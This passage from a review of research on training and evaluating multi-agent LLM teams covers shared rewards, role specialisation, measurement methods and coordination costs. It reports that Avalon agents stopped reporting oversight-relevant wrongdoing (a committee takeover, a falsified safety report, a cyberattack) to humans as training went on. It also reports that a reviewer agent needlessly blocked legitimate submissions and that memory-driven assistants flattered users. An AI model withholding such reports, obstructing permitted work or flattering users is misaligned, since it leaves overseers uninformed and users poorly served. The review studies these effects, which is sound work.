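| Then all agents, corrected reward | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Helpful reports became rarer when every agent received the same reward, as expected from the credit problem. But the differences in accuracy are small. The 2.49-point gap between the last two rows is about 32 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, and its standard error is roughly 1.8 points if the two sets of results are independent. The corrected version answered only about 13 more questions correctly than its starting point.

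Most of the improvement came from the example transcripts, which raised the score of a team running Ling-3-Flash from 58.0% to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning added one more point. The transcripts also lengthened the critical path from 251 steps to 403, and the corrected reward reduced it to 244, so the clearest benefit of assigning credit more carefully in this study was a faster team.

Wu and colleagues identify a risk in Moonshot's method. If a developer trains only the lead and then uses the new weights for the workers too, the lead will be paired with workers it didn't train with. Their result for training the lead alone doesn't refute the method, though, because they didn't use Moonshot's rewards for delegating.

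### Avalon-M1-Mini: one reward for everyone

In November 2026 the company General Reasoning published an experiment with a much simpler rule. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a team the same advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution. To train their 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, they fine-tuned a base model published by NVIDIA on about 38,000 example transcripts from another model. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 training environments, which ranged from software projects to financial simulations.

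Each task begins with one agent, the CEO, which plans a team. It can hire specialists up to a set limit, never more than eight, and it writes each one's role and chooses its tools. It can later dismiss specialists and hire others. All the agents share the same weights, so a "Quantitative Analyst" differs from a "Data Engineer" only in its instructions, tools and history. The team disbands when the task ends, and the CEO builds a new one from scratch for the next task.

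The agents share a file system, an archive for longer documents and a message board with channels for different topics. An agent can follow a channel in full, receive only short previews or mute it, which limits how much of its context other agents' messages take up. Agents can also send private messages, and any agent can read a teammate's entire working record, including its reasoning. An agent sees new messages only at the start of its next turn.

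Zarov and colleagues summed the rewards the team earned and compared the total with those of 15 other attempts at the same task. They applied the resulting advantage to every token any agent wrote. To reduce noise, they used large batches, starting at 200 groups of attempts per update and rising to as many as 900. They also penalised the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so the number it hired is weak evidence of how many it needed.

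A shared reward does not by itself give the agents a reason to work in parallel. If one agent working for ten hours gets the same result as eight agents working for two, both earn the same reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and gave the team the reward it had earned by then. This requires tasks that can be scored before they are finished, such as a software project scored by how many tests pass.

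Suppose a single agent can get 100 tests to pass in an hour, while a team of four spends half an hour planning and then passes 80 tests an hour per agent. At a two-hour limit, the single agent has passed 200 tests and the team 480. If the project had only 400 tests and no time limit, both would eventually earn full marks, and the team would get no extra reward for planning and exchanging messages. In training, 35–50% of attempts typically ran until the limit. The others ended earlier and got no extra reward for finishing sooner.

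### How the teams changed

Over the 200 steps, the CEO changed the roles it hired for. In the 15 environments where teams build software from scratch, "lead" roles such as Lead Engineer made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. Across all environments, the share of hires with titles such as verifier or tester rose from 8% to 19%, and the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The changes also depended on the type of work, with the CEO hiring more risk managers in business simulations and replacing some researchers with verifiers in deep-research tasks.

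Opening plans for software projects also changed during training. Early on, 71% of them split the program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did. The share of plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%. In a task to write a football management game, every specialist on an early team reported to the CEO. On a later team, a Lead Developer built the basic game, other agents extended it, and an independent tester worked directly with the CEO.

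The time limit and the mix of tasks both changed during training, and either could have altered the plans. But lead roles also rose from about 2% to 8.2% of hires on EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems that the model did not train on and that always had a 12-hour limit. So the model itself seems to have changed, as well as the conditions.

The hiring penalty may be another reason for the increase in testers. The CEO loses reward for leaving places empty but gets the best results when one agent writes most of the code. It therefore has to give the other agents different work, and reviewing rarely interferes with the builder. Zarov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for example by training a team without the penalty. They acknowledge that the example transcripts and the built-in CEO may also have shaped the roles that emerged.

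Anthropic advised against separating builders from testers, because a tester may not know the reasons behind the code. Avalon's testers can read the builder's full record, which may reduce that problem.

### Why the lead builds

The economist Roy Radner argued in 1993 that efficient organisations are hierarchies because managers condense information. Each manager combines reports from the people below and passes a summary upwards, so no one at the top has to read everything.

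Avalon's CEO relied on its lead engineers much as this theory predicts. It looked at a lead's working record 25 times as often as another specialist's, and it looked at the other specialists 89% less than a CEO without a lead engineer did. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's.

However, the lead engineers spent little of their time summarising. They made twice as many calls to tools that produce work as the other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. One lead wrote most of a chess engine and also reported to the CEO that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing, listing which teammate was handling each group of remaining failures.

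Zarov and colleagues compare this with the "surgical team" that Frederick Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which one programmer writes the important code and the others assist. The difference from Radner's theory probably comes from the kind of work and from the software around the agents. In Radner's firm, information is scattered until a manager combines it, whereas in a software project everyone's work is combined in the program, and the agent that writes most of it knows its state. Avalon's agents can also read one another's records, so the CEO can check the lead's work without waiting for a report. If team members could see only messages, a lead might have to spend more time summarising.

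### Whether the teams did better

Reinforcement learning raised Avalon-M1-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes runs with a single agent, so some of the gain may have come from better individual work.

Zarov and colleagues measured the team's contribution by comparing the trained model working alone with the same model running a team of up to eight hires. The team scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The researchers also ran two controls. In one, a single agent could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately on the same task and a ninth run of the model picked the best answer.

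| Benchmark | Single agent | Team | Single agent, matched tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
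| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (software repair) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

Where the team beat the single agent, the single agent recovered about four-fifths of the gain when allowed to write as much as the team. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the team on average and beat it on web search, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the model can recognise the right answer. Teams kept a clearer advantage on JobBench, where the work divides into parts.

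The single agent and the team were matched only on the tokens they wrote. A team reads far more, because every agent has its own context and many read one another's messages, so matching them on all tokens might favour the single agent. About 90% of the training tokens came from teams, which may also have left the model less practised at working alone. Zarov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train a comparable model only as a single agent, so it isn't known whether the same training without teams would have produced a stronger model.

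Teams did not help on the coding benchmarks. Scores fell by only two of 51 tasks on software repair but by six of 89 on Terminal-Bench, and were almost unchanged on a third coding benchmark. This is surprising because the model's teams had changed most on software projects during training. However, those projects were large programs written from scratch, while the benchmarks that got worse mostly consist of shorter tasks with less to divide.

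The strongest result is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each run would take without server delays, based on its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. On this measure, the team reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with matched tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents. A hard proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent with matched tokens 132 minutes. But the team was often slower than a single agent working normally, taking between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long on most benchmarks. On short medical questions, the team took three times as long because of the time spent on planning and hiring.

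On EdgeBench, the single agent made faster progress at first. Teams with two or four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours, and after 12 hours they scored 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent and 18.1% for a team with eight hires. These gaps are too small to say much about the best team size. Coordination took a larger share of the agents' time as teams grew, which may partly explain why the largest team did no better than the single agent.

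Two models that had not trained in this setup did worse when running a team than when working alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model as Avalon, and the larger Inkling Small each lost points on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with average losses of 2.7 and 5.2 points respectively. Zarov and colleagues note that the models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Delegation lowered the untrained Ling-3-Flash's BrowseComp score from 59.0% to 58.0%, but raised the trained version's from 66.5% to 73.5%. Larger models gained without this training, however. Qwen3.8-Max rose from 63.2% to 72.3% in the same setup, so training in teamwork may matter most for models that can't already manage it.

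### Cooperation and reporting to humans

Zarov and colleagues also tested how a shared reward affects behaviour in situations outside training. Agents became more helpful within their teams, and the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But the model did not become more cooperative in general. In one game, eight agents each choose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that they receive only if at least six of them choose it. Between training steps 50 and 200, the share choosing the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but did not use more selfish language.

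A more worrying change appeared in three scenarios about human oversight. Agents could take control away from a human committee, were asked to sign a falsified safety report, or faced a cyberattack that other agents pressured them to join. They almost always refused at every stage of training, but they became less likely to tell a human. In the committee scenario, agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector at step 50, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or the committee. Reports about the cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. Reports about the falsified document also fell, but later mostly recovered.

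The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training made the agents inward-looking because it never rewarded contacting someone outside the team, but they say they haven't tested this. Testing it would take at least two more training runs, one that rewards reports to outsiders and one that trains a single agent on the same tasks. The single-agent run is needed to tell whether the shared reward is to blame, because any long training on tasks that never call for a report might have the same effect.

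### A separate adapter for each agent

In Avalon, training changed how one model divides work among copies of itself. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026) instead tested specialisation in the weights, giving each agent its own adapter and using models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Every agent received the same team reward, but training updated each adapter only on its own agent's decisions.

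In this study, seven agents playing Cleanup divided themselves into cleaners and eaters. The team collected about 93 apples per game when each agent had its own adapter, but only 0.1 when all seven shared one. The shared adapter sometimes learned to clean and sometimes to eat, but it could not do both at once. When every agent ate, the river filled with dirt and the apples stopped growing, and when every agent cleaned, no one collected the apples.

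Avalon's agents also share one set of weights, yet they divide the work, probably because the CEO gives each agent a different job description, so the same weights receive different text and behave differently. The Cleanup agents had no role labels and could tell themselves apart only by details such as their number and position. Separate adapters gave them another way to become different. The Cleanup study doesn't test whether written roles would have made the shared adapter work.

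Separate adapters were not enough by themselves. The agents normally picked from a short menu of actions possible at that moment. When they had to write their own commands instead, a team with the same separate adapters collected about 60 apples, and all seven agents ate. The split into cleaners and eaters also needs confirmation, because the researchers checked who did what in only one trained team.

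The same method produced no cooperation in the cooking game Overcooked. Two agents worked in separate halves of a kitchen, each with everything it needed to make and deliver soup. After training they delivered 6.8 soups per game, but one agent did nearly all the work, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed anything to each other. This uneven split would be visible in the log, but the reward alone would look like the result of teamwork.

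The researchers then changed the kitchen so that one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered about 7.6 soups per game, and neither agent could deliver any alone.

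## Testing whether agents specialise and whether it helps

A record of who did what can make two agents look like specialists when they aren't. In the first Overcooked kitchen tested in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, one agent did nearly all the work while the other mostly waited. When each agent played alone in that kitchen, one delivered four soups and the other two. Both had learned the whole job, so the waiting agent was not doing anything its partner needed.

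To show that agents have specialised usefully, a study needs evidence that they behave differently, that the differences last from one task to the next, and that the team does better work because of them. Many studies provide evidence only for the first. Dochkina's agents chose different roles within each task and took new ones for the next. ASPEC's specialists kept their prompts and memories and beat the plain model, but probably not because of what they knew about their fields.

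### Measuring who does what

The simplest measure is how concentrated each agent's tasks are. The index that Li used for the forecasting learners runs from 0 for a generalist to 1 for a full specialist. It is based on entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread:

concentration = 1 − *H* / log *R*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

For a task log, *R* is the number of kinds of task and each *p* is the share of the agent's tasks of one kind. With four kinds, an agent that spends 82% of its tasks on one and 6% on each of the others has an *H* of 0.67. Log 4 is 1.39, so the agent's score is 1 − 0.67/1.39 = 0.52. *Holos* (2026) applies entropy to the ten tools that its system gives each agent, but this describes which tools the agents received, not how they used them.

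Concentration can be high even when one agent does almost everything. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026), which studies a population of image models, therefore adds a measure called utilisation. This is the entropy of the agents' shares of the work, divided by log *K*, where *K* is the number of agents, so it is 1 when all agents do equal amounts. The study also credits each input to the model that performs best on it, not the one that received it. This tests skill better than a task log does, but it requires every agent to attempt every task.

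Neither measure shows whether roles last. A simple check is to compare an agent's task shares in two periods and add up the smaller share for each kind of task. The result is 1 if the agent's mix of work didn't change. The table applies all three measures to imaginary teams of three agents that handle filings, news and regulators for two months.

| How the team divides its work | Concentration | Utilisation | Overlap between months |
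|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent does 80% its own kind and 10% each of the others | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, but every agent moves to a new kind in the second month | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Each agent does equal amounts of all three kinds | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each agent does only its own kind, but 90% of all tasks are filings | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Concentration alone can't distinguish steady specialists from agents that change jobs, and generalists get a full score on overlap alone, much as they do on Ji and colleagues' lock-in score. Small samples also inflate concentration. An agent that takes ten tasks at random from three kinds will score about 0.10 on average, so researchers should compare a team's score with scores from randomly shuffled logs.

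Task logs also don't show duplicated work. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang and colleagues compared the numbers that a planning agent and a solving agent wrote for the same mathematics problem. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different values that appear in both messages divided by the number that appear in either. If the planner writes 2, 5, 12 and 60 and the solver writes 5, 12, 60 and 72, three of the five different values appear in both, so the similarity is 0.6. Yang and colleagues then subtracted the similarity between messages about unrelated problems, which also share some numbers. With the model gemma-4, the remainder was 0.16 with role prompts and 0.45 without them, so without roles the solver was largely redoing the planner's calculations.

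Their main measure, functional collapse, is the share of first rounds in which every agent gives its own final answer. At 100%, each of the three agents tries to solve the problem in turn, whatever its job title.

### Riedl's test for coordination

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group's behaviour contains information that no single member's behaviour does. In the main experiments, ten agents running GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach a target such as 254 only if some agents guess higher than others.

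The test uses mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Riedl splits the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

*I*(both agents now; both agents next) = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows only one pick can do no better than guess the result, but an observer who knows both can predict it exactly, so all of the information the picks provide about the result is synergistic.

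Another of Riedl's tests covers the whole group:

score = *I*(group error now; group error next) − Σ *I*(one agent's guess now; group error next)

A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future value better than the agents' separate guesses do when added together. The score can be negative even when there is synergy, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that has it.

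Any sequence of guesses will produce some apparent pattern, so Riedl compared the scores with those of scrambled data. One kind of scrambling mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' sequences in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but stopped it lining up with the others'. Riedl also used a separate statistical model to test for lasting differences between agents, checking whether some consistently guessed above or below an equal share of the target and whether agents changed their guesses at different rates.

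Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions plus a persona for each agent, and a persona plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The pooled results showed synergy with all three. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the group-level test at the 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance, so the method is better for assessing many runs together than for showing synergy in one team.

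Lasting differences between agents appeared in more groups when the agents had personas, and in still more when they were also told to think about others. With that instruction, the guesses of any three agents also helped predict the group's next error. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. In a later regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did, which fits the idea that a team needs both different contributions and a shared aim. Riedl's estimate of how much the instruction raised success by increasing synergy narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053).

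The experiment therefore shows that the agents behaved differently from one another but did not get better results. The differences lasted through a game, but each agent's persona stayed in its prompt throughout, and Riedl didn't test whether the differences would carry over to another kind of task. The game also wasn't meant to show that teams beat a single agent, which could find the number by repeatedly halving the range.

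### Deleting the roles of planner, executor and reviewer

Yang and colleagues tested whether giving agents roles improves a team's work. In their teams, a planner breaks down a competition mathematics problem, an executor works out an answer and a reviewer checks it. The agents take turns for up to six cycles. When the reviewer approves an answer, the program submits it to an evaluator, a separate model call that can see the correct answer. The evaluator either passes the answer, which ends the run, or fails it and returns a hint. If the reviewer doesn't approve, the team starts another cycle without outside feedback.

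For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave all three agents the same short prompt, with instructions to work on the problem together and each give their current best answer. They kept the order of turns, the limit on model calls and the evaluator the same. In each team, one model played all three agents.

| Model | Functional collapse with roles | Collapse without roles | First answer correct with roles | First answer correct without roles |
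|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 97.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

The roles divided the work. Most of the difference came from the planner, whose role prompt forbade it to answer. Gemma-4's planner never answered when the agents had roles and answered 98% of the time when they didn't. Some of this loss of specialisation comes directly from the shorter prompt used without roles, which asks every agent for an answer.

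But the division of labour didn't make first answers more accurate. The same model runs every agent, so the planner has no ability that the executor lacks. Gpt-oss scored five points higher without roles. Its answers vary more between attempts, so three full attempts may give it more chances to be right, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### The reviewer as a bottleneck

The larger difference appeared after a wrong first answer. With roles, gemma-4 later solved 22.2% of the problems it first got wrong, compared with 60.9% without roles. Its final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without. The team without roles corrected its wrong first answers more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark, including two on college science problems.

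The reviewer was often responsible, because it withheld answers that the evaluator could have corrected. On the problems gemma-4 first got wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of 316 such runs, the reviewer never approved an answer. The prompt forbade approval right after a failed submission, but that rule explains only 19% of the refusals, and more than half came before the team had submitted anything. The reviewer probably refused so often because it was told to criticise and kept looking for faults until it found some.

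Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts word for word but had the program submit the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. On the same problems, the team without roles recovered from 54.9% of its failures, and a paired comparison showed no difference between the two teams. The reviewer's power to block submissions therefore seems to have done more harm than its criticism or the division of labour.

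The team with roles may even have used each piece of feedback slightly better. Yang and colleagues cut the other team's runs short so that both teams had received the same number of verdicts. Recovery was then 0.9 points higher with roles, well within the margin of error. After they corrected for a flaw in the scoring, the difference was 2.9 points and statistically significant. The comparison is coarse because neither team could recover in the matched version when the team with roles had received only one verdict, which was the case for most of gemma-4's problems.

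These results depend heavily on an evaluator that knew the right answer. Teams could submit wrong answers without penalty, and the run stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the team that submitted most had an advantage. The hints might also have given answers away, although at most 2.3% of failing verdicts contained the answer word for word. Software tests can play a similar role in practice, but no such evaluator exists for the merger question. If each submission went to a client, a reviewer that held back doubtful answers might be worth having.

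### A missing message and missing runs

Two other results from the study show how a test of roles can mislead. In the team with roles, the evaluator's feedback reached the agents through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting those prompts would also delete the feedback. Yang and colleagues deliberately tested this version, and Gemma-4 recovered on only 5.1% of its failures, against 22.2% with roles and feedback. When they added feedback to the team without roles, its rate rose to 60.9%. A researcher who hadn't noticed that the first comparison also removed feedback would have wrongly concluded that roles quadruple recovery.

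In one version of the experiment, output formats enforced the roles, so the planner had no field for an answer. Between 8% and 17% of these runs, depending on the model, never finished because the agents kept breaking the format. With unfinished runs counted as wrong, enforcement lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for gemma-4 and 0.5 for gpt-oss, and raised it by 1.8 for Llama. Excluding those runs would have made enforcement appear to help all three models.

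Yang and colleagues decided how to count unfinished runs before collecting the data. Such pre-registration keeps researchers from choosing the analysis with the most attractive result. The team registered five analyses, mostly about enforcing roles. The primary one tested whether the effect of enforcement on accuracy differed between models. It found no reliable difference, though two of its three comparisons had too few problems to detect a plausible one. The team also planned to check that enforcement would stop the planner from calculating, but it did not. The planner could no longer write an answer, but it still did much of the work.

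The best-known results were exploratory. Yang and colleagues registered the comparison of roles with no roles, both without feedback, as a secondary, exploratory analysis. They added the version with feedback later and wrote down its design before collecting its data, but they still label its results exploratory. The forced-submission test was also exploratory and used one run of one model, and the comparison with equal numbers of verdicts was added after the data were collected. The evidence against the reviewer's veto is strong for gemma-4 in this setting, but the tests need repeating with other models and in other settings.

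### Titles, procedures and tools

A role prompt often combines a job title, instructions for doing the job and a set of tools. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested these separately. They asked a single agent running GPT-4o-mini to write programs that train prediction models on five datasets. The agent had no title or was called a "Data Scientist", "Researcher", "Data Analyst" or "Engineer". In some runs it also received a procedure written to reflect expert practice, and in others a tool that reported each column's data type, variety of values and missing entries.

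The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for the four datasets that involve sorting items into categories. F1 combines the share of the program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Each range covers the scores for the different titles.

| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A title only | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
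| A procedure, with or without a title | 64.3–67.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 96.0–100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| A data tool, with or without a title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

Titles alone changed the score by at most half a point. Having the agent write its own plan first didn't help either. The procedure helped on every dataset in the table, and on Yelp it raised the score from 41.9 to 96.0 without a title. The tool helped a lot on WiFi, probably because the agent needed to know more about the data, but it lowered the score on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a capability helps an agent when it constrains how the agent works.

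The size of the procedure's effect is uncertain because each configuration ran only once, on a small model that is now old. A perfect score for predicting Yelp star ratings is also suspicious, since the program may have used a column that gives the rating away. Still, the difference between the procedure and titles is large on three datasets.

It also explains why role prompts affected behaviour so differently in the two studies. Yang and colleagues' prompts told each agent what it must and must not do, while a bare title leaves the model to act as it would have anyway. But a good procedure alone does not make an agent a specialist, since a developer could give the same procedure to the whole team.

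### Four tests for specialisation over time

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Orogat and colleagues, the designers fixed the differences between agents from the start. Testing whether agents become specialists through their work requires other methods: plotting a learning curve, wiping memories, swapping memories or tasks between agents, and comparing the team with generalists on the same budget. None of the studies described so far used all four methods on one team.

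To plot a learning curve, researchers give agents a stream of similarly difficult tasks and track how often they succeed. The stream has to be long. Suppose an agent's true success rate on filings rises from 70% to 80%. With 50 early tasks and 50 late ones, the measured difference has a standard error of about 8.6 points, so the gain would be hard to distinguish from luck. With 400 tasks in each group, the standard error is about 3 points.

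Most published learning curves don't measure a specialist's skill. FlyRoute's tracked how often the router chose the right expert. Zhang and colleagues' tracked single agents, whose notes got worse with rewriting. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents with different tools compete in a simulated market. The population worked through mathematics problems from easy to hard, and improved both on the easy levels and on harder ones that it couldn't solve at first. This learning curve is for the whole team, so it doesn't show how much each agent improved at its own job.

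Wiping an agent's memory shows how much its experience contributes. If its score stays the same, any advantage it has must come from its prompt, its tools or the tasks it receives. When Vu and colleagues wiped the memories of all of ASPEC's specialists, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. But the Architect could then choose different teams, so the drop may reflect changed assignments as well as lost experience. A cleaner test would wipe one agent's memory and keep sending it the same tasks.

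The result of a memory wipe also depends on what researchers delete. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) replaced an agent's experience with the agent's own short account of it, and all six models did worse. After eight agents had each briefed the next, the last did about as well as a single agent had after four "lives". When an agent that could read the full record wrote the note, most of the loss disappeared. So if researchers delete an agent's history but keep its notes, its score may fall because it took poor notes, even if the experience was valuable.

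### Swapping memories and tasks

Exchanging the full contexts of two agents that share the same weights must also exchange their behaviour, so a swap is informative only when it moves one part of the context at a time. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports swaps of this kind in a simulated social network. Fifty agents running Qwen3.5-122B each had a fixed persona and wrote their own memories while they posted, sent messages and joined groups. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then gave its memories to twenty other agents that kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian persona to agents that kept their own memories.

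Each kind of swap moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent on a set of personality questions, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. The two effects overlap because an agent writes its memories in character. In a separate test, two agents swapped memories and conversation histories in a running world, and each behaved like the other from its next turn.

Memory can therefore make agents with the same weights behave differently, but all twenty pairs used the same authoritarian agent. The world also had no tasks to score, so the experiment can't show whether exchanging memories would transfer a skill.

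Replacing an agent's memories with random ones is a useful control. *PersistBench* (2026) tested assistants whose stored memories led them to flatter users or bring up irrelevant personal facts. Replacing those memories with ones from randomly chosen other cases cut failure rates by 53 to 88 percentage points, which shows that the content of the memories caused the failures. A similar test could give a filings specialist another agent's notes to check whether the specialist's own notes help or whether any notes would. This works best when both agents use the same model, since *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) cites evidence that simply transferring memories between agents can lower performance.

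Swapping agents' tasks directly tests whether they have specialised skills. Suppose the filings worker succeeds on 80% of filings tasks and 60% of news tasks, and the news worker does the reverse. Swapping their jobs would lower the team's success rate from 80% to 60%, so both are specialists. If the filings worker instead scores 80% on filings and 70% on news, and the news worker scores 70% on filings and 60% on news, the team averages 70% before and after the swap, because the filings worker is better at both tasks by the same margin. ASPEC's transfer test is the nearest published example, and it found no loss when specialists worked outside their field.

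### Comparing specialists with generalists on the same budget

A team of specialists may beat one agent simply because it does more work, so the fairest comparison is with a team of generalists that can do the same amount of work. Yang and colleagues came close to this by testing a team without roles that had the same number of agents and the same limit on calls, and it did as well as the specialists or better. They also cite a September 2026 study by Dylan and colleagues, which held the number of model calls fixed and found that a planner, an executor and a critic did no better than a single agent. The specialists in both studies had assigned roles and no long record of work, so neither result rules out a benefit from experience.

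A team and a single agent can have the same cap on calls but use different numbers of them. Yang and colleagues also compared their teams with a single agent from an earlier set of runs under the same cap. With gemma-4, the single agent solved 86.9% of problems using about 3.2 calls per problem, while the team with roles solved 84.6% using about 6.8. With gpt-oss, the team was 1.3 points ahead, which could be chance. Zarov and colleagues instead matched the number of tokens written, and their single agent recovered most of the Avalon team's advantage.

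ASPEC's full system spent less than half as much as its general-purpose agents, so a larger budget can't explain its specialists' advantage. *Economy of Minds* added a generalist with every tool to a market of specialists working on financial tasks, and the generalist did not come to dominate. The paper attributes this to the generalist's prompt filling up with broad instructions while the specialists developed sharper rules for their own work. But the generalist competed inside a market whose rules decide which agents act, so the result doesn't show that specialists would beat a separate team of generalists.

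All four tests need several complete runs, because agents may take different roles each time. Vu and colleagues repeated ASPEC's search for specialists five times. The search kept producing experts in chemistry, biology and physics on GPQA, but the specialists varied on MMLU, a much broader set of questions. Alisch and colleagues ran their social world ten times from the same starting point and found that some pairs of agents repeatedly became regular partners. Pairs that formed in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. But they detected this pattern with only one combination of model and personas, so ten runs of one setup can't show that the same relationships would form in another.

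## What coordination costs

Comparing a team fairly with a single agent requires measuring the work that only teams do, such as writing briefs, reading reports, repeating one another's searches and settling disagreements. In the study described in the first section, Kim and colleagues (December 2025, revised 2026) measured this work by running the same tasks through all five arrangements.

### Overhead, efficiency and message density

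The study counts turns, where a turn is one round in which a model reasons and responds. Coordination overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

Coordination efficiency divides the team's success rate by the relative number of turns:

efficiency = success rate / (team's turns / single agent's turns)

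Message density is the number of messages that agents send one another per turn.

Suppose a single agent takes 8 turns on the merger question and gets half of such questions right. A lead agent with three workers takes 24 turns and gets 60% right. The lead sends three briefs, receives three reports, then asks the filings worker to confirm the price and gets a reply, which makes eight messages. The team's overhead is (24 − 8) / 8, or 200%, and its message density is 8 / 24, or 0.33. Its efficiency is 0.60 / (24 / 8), or 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the single agent.

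The efficiency score penalises teams heavily for extra turns. A team that takes three times as many turns as a single agent can't score above 0.33 even if it never fails, so this team could not have matched the single agent. The measure suits work in which a wrong answer does little harm. If a wrong price could lose the investor a lot of money, 16 extra turns may be worthwhile.

These are the averages that Kim and colleagues measured:

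| Arrangement | Turns | Overhead | Messages per turn | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 46.6% | 0.466 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 37.0% | 0.234 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 47.7% | 0.132 |
| Lead agent with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 46.3% | 0.120 |
| Lead agent plus peer links | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 45.2% | 0.074 |

Peers did 1.1 points better than a single agent and took 3.6 times as many turns. The paper concludes that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, and gives a lead agent with peer links as an example of extra messages that don't help. However, multiplying messages per turn by turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three arrangements that communicate. The lead with peer links took more turns but didn't send more messages, so its result isn't evidence about the effect of extra messages.

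### Were the budgets equal?

The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer ones, on web search, financial analysis, Minecraft crafting and office tasks. All but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had withdrawn by then, were also tested on software repair and command-line tasks.

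Kim and colleagues gave every configuration the same prompts and tools, and report matching the total reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. If so, a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn over 7.2 turns, while a team with a lead and peer links had about 110 per turn over 44.3 turns. Coordination overhead would then reduce the reasoning in each turn without increasing the total tokens used.

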